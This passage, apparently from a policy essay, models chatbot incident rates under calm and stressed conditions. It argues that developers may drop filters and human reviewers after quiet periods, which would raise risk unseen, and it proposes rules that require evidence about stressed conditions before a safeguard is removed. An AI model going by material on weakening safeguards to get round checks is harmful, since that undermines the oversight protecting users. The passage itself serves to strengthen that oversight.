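Low incident rates could encourage developers to loosen safeguards, just as risk-based capital rules can encourage lending in good years. Filters and human reviewers cost money and annoy users, and may seem unnecessary after several months with few incidents.

Suppose the chatbot has a filter that stops half of all successful attacks but does little on ordinary days. After a calm quarter, the developer removes it. The calm rate rises from 2 to 2.1 incidents per million uses, or from 60 to 63 incidents in a month with 30 million uses. Monthly counts vary by more than that by chance, so the developer would not notice the rise. But the stressed rate doubles from 40 to 80 per million, and the long-run average rises from 3.9 to 6.0.

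There is no direct evidence that quiet periods cause developers to loosen safeguards. The Brennan Center's repeated tests of Meta AI and Gemini showed that some developers have loosened them, but they did so as an election approached, so calm conditions are an unlikely explanation. Competition or the release of a new model could also lead to looser safeguards.

A ban on removing safeguards would be too strict, because some safeguards fail under stress. When Waymo cut confirmation requests after the blackout, it removed a human check but probably made the fleet safer in a large outage. The model rule would allow such a change if the developer showed that the stressed rate would not rise. The developer would need evidence from a simulation or a real episode, and could not rely on a low calm rate alone.

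### Why monitoring of present conditions should continue

The long-run estimate responds slowly to a real change. Suppose a new method of attack spreads and the chatbot's calm rate rises permanently from 2 to 10 incidents per million uses. With a million uses a day, daily incidents would rise from about 2 to about 10, and anyone watching the current figures would notice within days. After a month, the average for the past twelve months would have risen only from 3.9 to 4.4 per million.

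A high current rate should be enough to trigger extra precautions at once, and so should a forecast like the one that led Waymo to reduce its fleet before the November 2026 storm. The developer should be allowed to remove those precautions only if the long-run and stressed estimates are low enough too, because it would expect a few quiet weeks even if the next attack were going to be severe.
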